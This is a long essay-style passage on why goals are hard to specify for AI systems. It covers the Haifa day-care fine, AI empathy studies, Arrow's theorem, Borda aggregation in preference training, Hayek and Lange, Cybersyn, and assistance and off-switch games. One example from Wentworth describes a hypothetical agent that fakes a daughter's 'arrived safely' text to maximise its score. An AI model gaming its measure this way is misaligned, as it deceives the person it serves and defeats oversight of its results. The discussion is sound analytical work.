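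This resembles Callard's account of aspiration, but Talbott's evidence for it is weak. He cites the psychologist Alfred Adler's claim that 70% of art students had some optical anomaly, which means little unless we know how many other students had one. He also mentions Joan of Arc and the first woman doctor, but people who went against their profiles and failed are harder to name. Talbott calls weighing the past "critically important", so he objects only to letting the analysis settle the matter.

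Talbott (1995), in *Can We Transcend Computation?*, also makes a more general argument about language, which he takes from the English writer Owen Barfield. He compares a report giving an enemy's map coordinates with the instruction "Love your enemy". Almost nobody could misread the coordinates. The instruction is much less exact, yet people have changed their lives over it. He thinks accuracy and meaning depend on each other like the poles of a magnet, because an accurate statement has to be about something and a meaningful one has to be accurate enough for somebody to understand it.

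People face this trade-off when they give goals to a machine. "Be home by six on at least three evenings a week" is easy to check, but a father can do it while ignoring his children. The goal he cares about is "be a good father", but two people could disagree for years over whether he had met it.

Talbott concedes that nobody can prove computers have the limits he describes, since a proof would require putting everything human into the language of proof. That makes his position hard to test, but his example of machine translation has been easier to check. Talbott (1995), in *What This Book Was About*, says machine translation fails badly on language that dictionary definitions can't explain. That was a fair description in 1995, but translation systems have since improved enormously. He also argues that a programmer must understand a task before she can extract its logical structure for the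 machine. This applies less well to language models, because they pick up patterns from text and nobody writes out the structure of a conversation for them.

Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian legal scholar, makes a more political objection. In work from the early 2010s, partly with the philosopher Thomas Berns, she describes "algorithmic governmentality", in which governments and companies gather traces of behaviour, search them for correlations, and act on the resulting profiles. They may change the offers people see, or send inspectors to people who match a pattern. Nobody has to ask these people for their reasons or give them any. If a benefits office investigates a man because his electricity use correlates with fraud, he can't explain himself as he could if he were accused of breaking a rule, because there is no accusation to answer.

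Rouvroy's criticism is strongest where people have a right to an explanation. But officials have always influenced behaviour without asking people for their reasons. Speed bumps do this, and few drivers feel wronged by them. People's stated reasons can also be prejudiced or self-serving, and a clerk who hears them may treat applicants less fairly than a formula would.

### The day-care fine

According to the signal account, people will do something less if it costs them more. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested this at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children, and the contract specified no consequence for lateness.

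In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about 2.70 dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The other four centres did not introduce a fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

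| Centres | Weeks 1–4, no fine anywhere | Weeks 5–16, fine at six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine doubled lateness at the centres that introduced it. In the last four weeks, those centres had the same rules as in the first four, yet parents came late more than twice as often. (The further rise after the fine ended was not statistically significant.)

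Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. In one, parents had been unsure what would happen if they were late too often, and may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. They learned from the fine that nothing worse was coming, and removing the fine didn't bring the fear back. In Boulding's terms, the notice changed their image of the manager. This explanation works even if parents are perfectly rational and selfish.

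In the other explanation, the fine changed what being late meant to parents. Before the fine, a teacher who waited was doing them a kindness, and decent people don't take advantage of kindness. Afterwards, she was providing a service they could buy as often as they liked. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini add another norm: "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They admit that they need three norms to explain three facts, which is not very satisfying.

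They also mention that a teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for another, so lateness may have encouraged more lateness. They conclude that they can't tell from their data which of the two main explanations is right. The study is good evidence against the simple signal account, but it doesn't show whether parents changed their beliefs about the manager or their view of the act.

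A related experiment by the same researchers comes closer to isolating meaning, because participants had no hidden threat to learn about. The researchers paid people 60 shekels to take part and asked them 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. But participants may still have inferred from such a tiny payment that the experimenters didn't care much about the answers.

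*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the design at ten centres, this time recording each family's delays. Lateness rose again under the fine and rose significantly further after the fine ended. The families who had been late most often at the start increased their lateness most. This supports the original finding, but the report is brief and comes from the same two researchers.

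Other researchers later described a day-care centre to people in an online survey and got the opposite result. Respondents said that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would go back to their old habits once it ended. They showed little sign of regarding the fine as a price. People are not very good at predicting or explaining their own behaviour, so the field studies deserve more weight, but the survey suggests that the effect isn't universal.

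A French town provides better evidence of this. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) studied 32 after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from an average of 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had involved parents in planning the fine and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. At the council meeting that adopted it, the mayor described a parent who had been seen shopping at the supermarket, then arrived an hour late and did not apologise to the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

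Deschamps and Pénin think that these features together kept the fine from replacing parents' sense of duty. That is plausible, but the town introduced them all at once. The threat of exclusion also fits the information explanation, because parents in Asnières knew that something worse than a fine could happen. The towns also differed before the fines, when about 0.6% of pick-ups were late in Asnières, compared with nearly 5% at the fined centres in Haifa.

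In many settings incentives work as standard theory predicts. In the 1990s Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, switched from hourly pay to pay per windscreen. The economist Edward Lazear found that output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the rise came from the same workers doing more. They worked for money both before and after the change, so the new scheme probably didn't alter what the work meant.

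Rewards seem more likely to backfire with blood donation, because donors see it as a gift. Deschamps and Pénin cite early research in which moderate payments reduced the amount that students offered. But Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim later studied real American blood drives and found that gift cards brought in more donors. So designers can't assume that a reward will discourage a generous act or that it will encourage one. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expect that a large enough fine would have made parents punctual.

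### The same reply from a machine

In the day-care study, the fine changed both what lateness cost parents and what it might mean. Researchers can separate these effects more cleanly by keeping a message the same and changing only what people believe about its source.

Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and their co-authors did this in 2025 with expressions of sympathy. Zhao describes their first study in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (2025). Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and got a reply written by an AI. Some believed that another participant had written it, and others believed that an AI had. Those who believed in a human author rated the reply as more empathic, by a modest 0.34 standard deviations. The team found the same pattern across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to Hebrew University's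 *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025).

Zhao repeated the first study as a class project, using a different AI model. Her final sample had 272 people, and the difference was somewhat larger, at 0.47 standard deviations. Participants rated the supposed AI lower mainly on sharing their feelings and caring about them. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant for whether it understood them. This is roughly what the meaning account would predict, since most people accept that a machine can work out that they are sad, but not that it cares.

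Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) report weaker effects in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. They asked people to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. Humans had written half of the texts and GPT-4 the other half, and the researchers varied the authorship label independently of the real author. In the first experiment, with a final sample of 641 people, the label had no significant effect. In the second, with 500 people and a more prominent label, labelling a text as AI-written lowered its ratings for overall quality and for sharing the friend's feelings, but not significantly for understanding or caring.

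The results of Festor and colleagues are less of a contradiction than they look. They used a stricter threshold for significance than most psychologists do, and in their first experiment, texts labelled as AI had the lowest average on every measure, whether a human or an AI had written them. The researchers also excluded the roughly 31% of people who started that experiment but couldn't correctly recall their instructions. Their participants were judging advice to somebody else, while Rubin's had just described their own troubles and were reading a reply. The author plausibly matters more to the person receiving sympathy than to a bystander rating it.

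The words mattered at least as much as the label in these experiments. In the second one, readers rated GPT-4's advice 0.53 standard deviations above human advice for overall quality, regardless of label, while the label changed ratings by 0.26 standard deviations. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Desmond Ong and co-authors, finds both effects in the wider literature. People rate AI's words as more empathic than human words, but rate the same words lower when they think an AI wrote them. People also often prefer human sympathy even if they have to wait for it.

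A common explanation, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, is that sympathy takes a person's time and attention. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people read human sympathy as a sign of closeness and future commitment, and that it stops working as a sign when it becomes easy to produce or automated. Perry's *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026) reports experiments in which the effort people thought a human had made strongly predicted how much empathy and trust they felt.

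This would again be Boulding's account, with the label changing what people expect to happen next. But Rubin's participants valued the reply more when they thought a person had written it, even though that person was an anonymous stranger online who was unlikely to help them later. Perhaps people apply a habit from ordinary life where it no longer makes sense, or perhaps they want another person to have cared, whatever follows from it. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities, but a personal agent would have to treat them differently. It could satisfy someone who wants reliable help by providing it.

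### States of the world and their appearance

If people want a person to have cared, a perfect imitation of caring doesn't give them what they want, even if they never find out. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the general argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. You wouldn't know you were in it. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. He thought they also want contact with a reality that people haven't made.

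Most professional philosophers agree with him. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 77% said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would. But people may refuse because they dislike giving up the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they had always been in such a machine, and to choose whether to leave. When he told them that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real lives, or said that they were rich artists in Monaco, they split roughly evenly.

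Attachment to the status quo probably explains part of the original reaction, but it can't explain all of it, because about half of the students in the two milder versions wanted to leave the only life they had known. The prison version shows that people won't accept any hardship whatsoever to live in reality, but they could still value it. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later found that more people would take a pill with similar effects than would plug into the machine, so the tank and the wires put people off too. This evidence comes from imagined choices, but it is enough to show that many people care about more than how things seem to them, though some apparently don't.

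John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, drew out the consequences for machines in a 2020 post called *The Pointers Problem*. He argued that human values are about things in a person's model of the world, most of which the person never observes directly. For example, a father wants his daughter to get home safely, but he sees only the text she sends when she arrives.

Suppose an agent earns a point whenever that text appears on his phone. She arrives safely on 98% of evenings and texts him each time. Booking her a lift would raise the figure to 99.5%. But the agent would score highest by writing the text itself, because it would then appear on 100% of evenings. The father would be horrified, even though he would have exactly the experience he hoped for as long as nothing went wrong.

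Scoring the agent on her actual arrival would be better, but somebody would still have to connect "safe" in the father's model of the world to something in the agent's model, which is built from locations and times. If the agent equates "safe" with her phone being at the house, it would count her as safe even if she left the phone at home and went out. This is the pointing problem in Wentworth's title. The father's model can also be wrong. He may want his late mother's ghost to be at peace, and if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to what he wants.

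An agent might then look for what he would want if he knew better, perhaps to honour his mother's memory. That may be a sensible guess, but it is a guess about what the ghost meant to him, and data about ghosts would not improve it.

People sometimes want the appearance of something rather than the reality. They watch horror films because the danger isn't real, and they thank a host for a bad dinner. But a guest who enjoys polite untruths at dinner would usually object to them from her doctor. A system has to know what kind of situation she is in to tell whether she wants a polite untruth or the truth.

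### Putting the meaning into the outcome

Defenders of utility functions have a strong reply to most of these examples. If lateness that exploits a teacher's kindness differs from lateness that the parent has paid for, they can treat the two as separate outcomes and give each its own utility. They can do the same for sympathy from a person and from a machine, or for a real friendship and a simulated one.

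The philosopher John Broome worked out this reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to going mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. The apparent circle disappears if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Allais's choosers can use the same defence, since ending up with nothing after passing up a guaranteed 2,400 dollars is arguably a different outcome from just ending up with nothing.

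Broome saw that the defence proves too much, because if a theorist may split outcomes whenever preferences look inconsistent, the axioms rule nothing out. The dean's candidate could say that a full professorship is a different job when the alternative is an associate one. Broome therefore allowed a theorist to distinguish two outcomes only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice passes this test, but the colour of the ticket Maurice tears up presumably doesn't. The theorist must now judge which differences are worth caring about, and can't do so from the preferences alone. Taylor could reasonably say that this judgement reintroduces strong evaluation.

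George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's "Economics and Identity" (2000) adds a person's sense of who they are to the utility function economists use to model choices. In their model, people belong to social categories, such as soldier or mother, that have norms for how members should behave, and people lose utility when they violate those norms.

In such a model of the day-care centres, a mother might value an extra half-hour at work at 14 shekels and avoiding the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting at 20, so she comes on time. If her guilt stayed the same, a fine of 10 would raise the total deterrent to 30 and make her even less likely to be late. If the fine removes the guilt, the deterrent is only 10, and she stays at work. Once the fine ends, there is no deterrent unless the guilt returns.

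These numbers fit Haifa, and the model can fit Asnières equally well if we assume that the guilt survived the fine. The model predicts something only if researchers measure guilt separately or say beforehand which fines will remove it. Deschamps and Pénin's explanation could be turned into such a prediction. A fine of a given size should work better if the town tells parents how lateness affects the staff, and an experiment could test this by varying only whether parents are told. Akerlof and Kranton similarly use observations of workplaces, schools and the army to identify the norms before they apply the model. If researchers instead infer the norms from the behaviour that the norms are supposed to explain, the approach has very little content.

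An automated system that learns from choices faces a more practical version of the same trade-off. If it describes outcomes coarsely, it treats all the nurse's taxi rides as the same and leaves out the dark bus stop. If it describes them finely enough to make each ride unique (a wet Tuesday, after an argument, with a heavy bag), it can't use any of them to predict what she will do on Wednesday. It has to pick out the differences that matter to her, which is Dreyfus's problem again.

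### Systems that take in reasons

Most of these critics were writing about systems that handled coded facts, measurements or clicks. A personal agent built on a language model can read the nurse's message that she takes taxis because the bus stop frightens her, so its designers don't have to include street lighting as a variable in advance. When the tram line opens with a well-lit stop, the agent can suggest the tram, and if her reason is unclear, it can ask.

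This substantially weakens Dreyfus's argument as a claim about what machines can do, because these systems often pick out the relevant fact without a rule for it. It also lets Rouvroy's officials ask for reasons instead of relying on profiles, although a benefits office may still find it cheaper not to ask. And it lets a system record that the nurse thinks her urge to tell the story is spiteful, which counting her deleted drafts would not reveal.

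People still disagree about whether such a system understands what it reads. Bruner and Talbott would object that it manipulates the traces of other people's meanings. The psychologist Mark Thornton makes a milder version of this point about sympathy in an interview with the Association for Psychological Science. He compares an AI's reply to the average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of a cow, which is better than most individual guesses but involves no special insight. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compares 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 human ones, and its results fit his analogy. A single sequence of moves, such as validating a feeling and then paraphrasing it, matched 83–90% of the AI replies in the main sample, while human replies varied more.

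Using a formula doesn't prove that an agent lacks understanding, since good counsellors also use one. For most of what the nurse asks of an agent, the dispute over understanding may not matter. She can judge the agent by whether it applies her reason correctly to a case neither of them had thought of. What most people would like is a less reliable guide when her reasons are unusual. If she goes quiet after her mother's diagnosis because she wants to be left alone, an agent that validates her feelings every evening will be doing what most people would like, but not what she wants.

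The reasons people give can also be wrong, as the swapping experiments showed. An agent would do better to compare what the nurse says about herself with what she does, and ask her about any differences.

Some goals depend on who carries them out, so an agent can't satisfy them just by understanding them better. Suppose a friend of the nurse loses her father. An agent that knew both women well could write a beautiful letter of condolence, probably better than the nurse's. Rubin's results suggest that the friend would value it less if she learned that an agent wrote it, because part of what she wanted was for the nurse to sit down and think about her. The agent could instead remind the nurse to write, or suggest a memory to mention, but the friend might discount that letter too, since Perry reports that even AI-edited replies lose credibility. Keeping the help secret would preserve the letter's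 effect, but the friend would have only the appearance of what she wanted.

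## Combining many people's goals into one objective

An agent that helps the nurse with a letter of condolence must consider two people's wishes, while a system that ran her town would have to choose for thousands. Even if every resident had fixed goals, knew them and reported them truthfully, the system would still need a rule for combining all their rankings into one.

### Arrow's theorem

The town can afford a night bus, a swimming pool or a new clinic, and its residents fall into three equal groups:

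- The first ranks them bus, pool, clinic.
- The second ranks them pool, clinic, bus.
- The third ranks them clinic, bus, pool.

Majority voting can produce a circular ranking even when each person's own ranking is consistent. For example, two-thirds of residents might prefer the bus to the pool, two-thirds the pool to the clinic, and two-thirds the clinic to the bus. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

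In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that such a rule might reasonably meet:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. Social ordering: the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers the bus to the pool, the bus ranks above the pool.
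4. Non-dictatorship: nobody's preferences always prevail regardless of what the others want.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of the bus and the pool depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put the clinic.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options, so anyone designing a rule has to give up at least one. Majority voting still works well for many combinations of rankings.

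| Way out | What it gives up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use majority voting only where opinions fit on one scale | Unrestricted domain | Can fail when people disagree about several things at once |
| Allow inconsistent ties | Part of social ordering | Gives each member of some group a veto |
| Sometimes overrule everybody | Weak Pareto | Hard to justify, except perhaps to protect private choices |
| Let one person decide | Non-dictatorship | Others count only when that person is indifferent |
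| Give points for position in each ranking | Independence | A losing option can change the winner |
| Ask for grades, such as "good" or "poor" | Arrow's restriction to rankings | The grades must mean much the same to everyone |
| Add up comparable utilities | Arrow's restriction to rankings | Somebody has to decide how one person's gain compares with another's |

The first solution is often available. If the only issue is how much to spend on the pool, each resident may have a favourite amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces a consistent ranking and the middle voter's favourite wins. Discussion sometimes brings people's rankings closer to this pattern.

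The economist Amartya Sen showed that respecting individual rights can mean overruling a preference that everyone shares. In his example, a prudish man would like nobody to read a certain novel, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would like to read it, but would rather the prude read it. If each man decides about his own reading, the neighbour reads the book and the prude doesn't. Yet both would prefer that the prude read it and the neighbour didn't. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Sen's result, as well as Arrow's, to AI systems trained on human preferences. A system that always follows unanimous preferences, whatever they are, can't also guarantee more than one person's rights.

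A designer of automated systems would probably first try to avoid Arrow's result by comparing people's utilities. Suppose that opening the clinic an hour earlier raises the nurse's utility by 0.3 and lowers a colleague's by 0.4. The total falls, so the clinic should keep its current hours. But the scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary. If we multiply all the nurse's numbers by ten, her gain of 3 outweighs her colleague's loss. Sen proved that knowing how strongly each person prefers things doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless those strengths can be compared between people.

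People often make rough comparisons of how much different people stand to gain or lose, for example when they give up a seat to someone on crutches. Arrow's view that such comparisons make no sense therefore seems too strong. An automated system needs an explicit rule, though, and the obvious rules are crude. One gives everybody's best outcome a 1 and their worst a 0. It treats a man whose worst outcome is a dull evening as having as much at stake as a woman who might lose her home. Money is another common measure, and Zuckerberg's proposed auction for computing power would use it.

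### The voting rule inside preference training

Companies that train chatbots on preference feedback also combine the views of people who disagree, usually without choosing a voting rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the standard method implicitly uses the Borda count. Under this rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

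Suppose 100 raters judge three answers to a medical question. A is direct, B is cautious and C is a refusal. Sixty raters rank them A, B, C, and the other forty rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B, cautious | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C, refusal | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows the same pattern in an example where five people choose a colour.

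In practice, training fits the reward model's scores to the raters' picks using the Boltzmann rule, without anyone adding up points. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rates against its rivals add up to the same total as its actual win rates. A wins 60% of the time against B and 60% against C, a total of 1.2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, a total of 1.4. These are the Borda totals divided by 100. An answer with a higher score always has a higher total of predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers in Borda order.

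In this example, B's score is about 0.31 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Three scores can't reproduce all three percentages, and everybody's preference for B over C raises B's score.

This result comes from how the Borda count weighs the raters' opinions, not from Arrow's theorem. The answers lie on a single scale from direct to refusing, so a majority vote would rank them A, B, C without a cycle. The Borda count arguably weighs opinions better than a majority vote does, since forty people put A last and nobody puts B last. If the sixty only slightly prefer A, B may be the fairer choice.

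B wins only because C, the refusal, is one of the options. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40, so whoever decides which answers to include can change the winner. Raters can also change it. If 21 of the sixty who prefer A to B pretend to prefer C to B, B falls to 119 points and A wins. Raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score, conditions that real training only approximates. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that a linear reward model can also go against majorities, even when every pair gets the same number of comparisons. By contrast, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and co-authors that preference training follows majorities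 when a single rater labels each comparison. The Borda result is therefore a good guide to how the method tends to handle disagreement, but it doesn't precisely describe any company's chatbot.

Following the majority wouldn't always be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 50. Including it raises utility by an average of 9.2 points per user (0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1), but four in five users prefer answers without it, so training on their comparisons removes it.

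Asking more users to compare answers wouldn't help, because a comparison doesn't show how much the choice matters to the user. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. They also warn against simply giving strong preferences more weight, because following the people with the most extreme preferences may be dangerous.

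One proposal is for a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range would show designers where raters disagree. One test used data in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that judged answers by the bottom of their range did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. But judging by the bottom of the range gives extra weight to raters who object to an answer, which is sensible for bomb-making instructions but might also suppress blunt medical advice that most people want.

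*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares training methods by how much average utility they can lose in the worst case. Standard preference training does worse than Nash learning, which seeks an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that raters wouldn't reject in favour of any other. Nash learning would choose A in the medical example. It would still leave out the Pell Grant, because a large majority prefers an answer that doesn't mention the grant.

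### Lange's computer and Hayek's shipper

Economists argued about how to combine people's wants long before chatbots existed. In the 1930s they disagreed over whether a socialist state could set sensible prices. In principle, the prices were the solution to a huge system of equations, but critics including Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins said nobody could solve it in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand.

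In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that his reply would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age, slow and prone to booms and slumps. He would still have used it for some purposes, partly because he thought some economic processes were too complex for any computer.

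The size of the calculation is now a weaker objection to economic planning than it was. If an economy makes ten million products and each directly uses a hundred others, a planner needs a billion figures, not the hundred trillion that would describe every possible pair. *Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 2007) discusses whether millions of planning equations can be solved as part of its case for planning.

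But Lange's reply doesn't answer a different argument that Hayek had made in the meantime, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek accepted that if a planner had all the relevant information, including everyone's preferences, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", but he denied that anyone could have all that information. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is leaving half empty this week, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will soon be gone. Officials lose such knowledge when they lump different things together to produce statistics. Later writers add that much of it is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't easily put it into words.

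Hayek thought prices make local knowledge useful to people who don't have it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less, without knowing why it rose. They also don't need to agree on what tin is for. A market partly avoids Arrow's problem because nobody has to rank all the possible outcomes for society. But it gives more weight to the goals of people who can pay more.

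Lange's essay shows why solving the equations isn't enough. For long-term investment, he wanted planners to set an objective function, such as the largest increase in national income over a certain period, and have the computer calculate the rest. He doesn't explain how they should choose between income, leisure and equality, a choice that Arrow's theorem makes difficult. He also observed that investment creates new wants, as when a television industry creates demand for television sets. Planners who want to satisfy people would then have to decide whether to count the wants people have now or those the plan will give them.

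Recent arguments about machine learning mostly concern Hayek's side of the dispute. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can turn local, tacit knowledge into data that a central office can copy. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive that a customer loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn such preferences from its sales records. In their model, a firm has a headquarters and two local managers. If only the managers can have the local knowledge, the firm does better when they own the shops. Once headquarters can acquire that knowledge, central ownership becomes more attractive, especially if the shops gain a lot from coordination.

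Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could equally favour decentralization. Much of a restaurant chain's tacit knowledge is about marketing and supplies and is held at headquarters, so AI could let a local owner run a restaurant without the chain. He also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Would AI-enabled communism work* (Khaleej Times), takes Hayek's argument to imply that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle dispersed knowledge. But he questions whether markets will keep knowledge dispersed if a few large companies control the AI.

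There is fairly good evidence that AI can capture some local knowledge, and Walmart can stock the right ice cream without having all of it. But in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, everyone agrees on what the firm should produce more of and disagrees only about how to divide it. A town choosing between a bus, a pool and a clinic has no agreed output. A computer with every shopkeeper's private knowledge could calculate what each project would cost, and perhaps how many people would use it, but it could not determine whose wishes should count for more.

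### Cybersyn and the dial of contentment

In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile was nationalising factories faster than it could find people to manage them. Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development corporation, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help. The result was Project Cybersyn, a computer system that monitored production in state-run factories and warned managers when something looked wrong. Mises Wire's *Allende’s Central Planning Machine*, a critical article from a free-market institute, presents the project as a successor to Lange's idea, but the resemblance is limited because Cybersyn didn't calculate prices for the whole economy.

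The historian Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes how much of the project the team completed. A network of telex machines, which sent typed messages, linked factories to Santiago and worked well. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the network to find out where supplies were and which roads were open. Software for spotting unusual production figures ran in an early form, and a simulator of the national economy remained experimental. The team also built an operations room with screens on the walls and buttons in the armrests, but the government never ran the economy from it. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

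Beer also wanted the public to have a channel to the government. He proposed giving people a simple meter with a dial they could turn anywhere between unhappy and happy while watching a political broadcast. The system would add up the readings and show the total to the politicians and viewers during the broadcast. Beer's son built prototypes, but the government never installed the meters in people's homes. Viewers would at least have known that they were sending a message, whereas Dubarle's governing machine would have inferred the public's reactions from statistics.

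The meters could have given a quick warning. If the total dropped two minutes after a minister announced a rise in bread prices, officials would learn that something was wrong, even if no pollster had thought to ask about bread. A change in the total is also easier to interpret than its level, because each person can use the dial in their own way as long as they use it consistently.

But the minister couldn't learn from the total whether viewers disliked the price, the timing or his manner, or what they would prefer instead. The total also hides disagreement. If half the viewers turn the dial to 10 and half to 0, the average is 5, the same as if everybody were lukewarm. Adding up readings treats one person's 8 as equal to another's, and Arrow rejected such comparisons between people. Some viewers might not dare to turn the dial down if they thought the government could trace it. And a government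 that treated the total as its objective could raise it by broadcasting football instead of the bad news.

### Problems that nobody can finish stating

Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed list of options, and the Borda example shows that the winner can depend on which options are listed. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that many public problems have no such list. They called these problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil, and contrasted them with "tame" ones such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in chess.

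Rittel and Webber say that wicked problems have no definitive formulation, and poverty is one of their examples. If poverty means low income, a government can give people money. If its causes are poor skills or a weak regional economy, training or investment looks more suitable. Each description has its own measure of success, such as the number of households below an income line, the number of people in work or the region's output. A planner can't define the problem neutrally before searching for solutions, because choosing a definition already favours some solutions.

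Policy problems like poverty also have no stopping rule. A chess player knows when she has found checkmate, but a government has no similar way to know that it has solved poverty. It stops when it runs out of time, money or patience, or decides that the result is good enough. Simon's house-seller stops in much the same way, but she sets her own standard, while citizens disagree about what their government's standard should be.

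Rittel and Webber's idea of "wicked problems" became so popular that people now apply the label to almost any difficult problem. The political scientist B. Guy Peters complained in 2017 that it had become a fad, and that many supposedly wicked problems don't meet the ten original criteria. Some public problems do have a clear formulation and an end. The World Health Organization could declare smallpox eradicated in 1980 because people had stopped catching it. Others become manageable when people agree on a rough measure. With an official poverty line, a government can count the households below it and check whether a new benefit reduces their number, even though the line doesn't permanently define poverty.

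Calling a whole issue a wicked problem can hide the parts that a computer could handle. If a town decides to run a night bus, a system can work out a good timetable from passenger numbers and costs. If the council instead asked it to stop young people leaving town, the task would be much harder, because some of them may want a bus, others may want cheaper flats, and leaving may be the right choice for a few.

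## Systems that do not assume a fixed goal

A council that asks for help to stop young people leaving town might do better with a system that treats the request as a first attempt to say what the council wants. Researchers have proposed several designs that drop part of the fixed-goal model, but none drops all of it.

| Design | What it gives up | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | The system knows the goal | The person has a fixed goal and can recognise actions that serve it |
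| Standards for a role | The system should satisfy preferences, singly or combined | People can agree on how a system should behave |
| Moral graph | A group's choice is the sum of its members' preferences | People can say what matters to them, with help, and agree on what is wiser |
| Structured models of value | Every preference counts, whatever lies behind it | People have lasting values that a system can represent |
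| Constructive Alignment | Preferences stay put | A person's wellbeing over time gives the system something to maximise |
| Written guidance | Designers can reduce good help to a formula | A model can work out a user's aims from a conversation |

### Uncertainty about the goal

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same situation and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine therefore has a reason to learn what the person wants by watching, asking or waiting. This is one answer to Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine, because nobody has to write that purpose down correctly at the start.

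*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this kind to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and give the person a chance to stop it.

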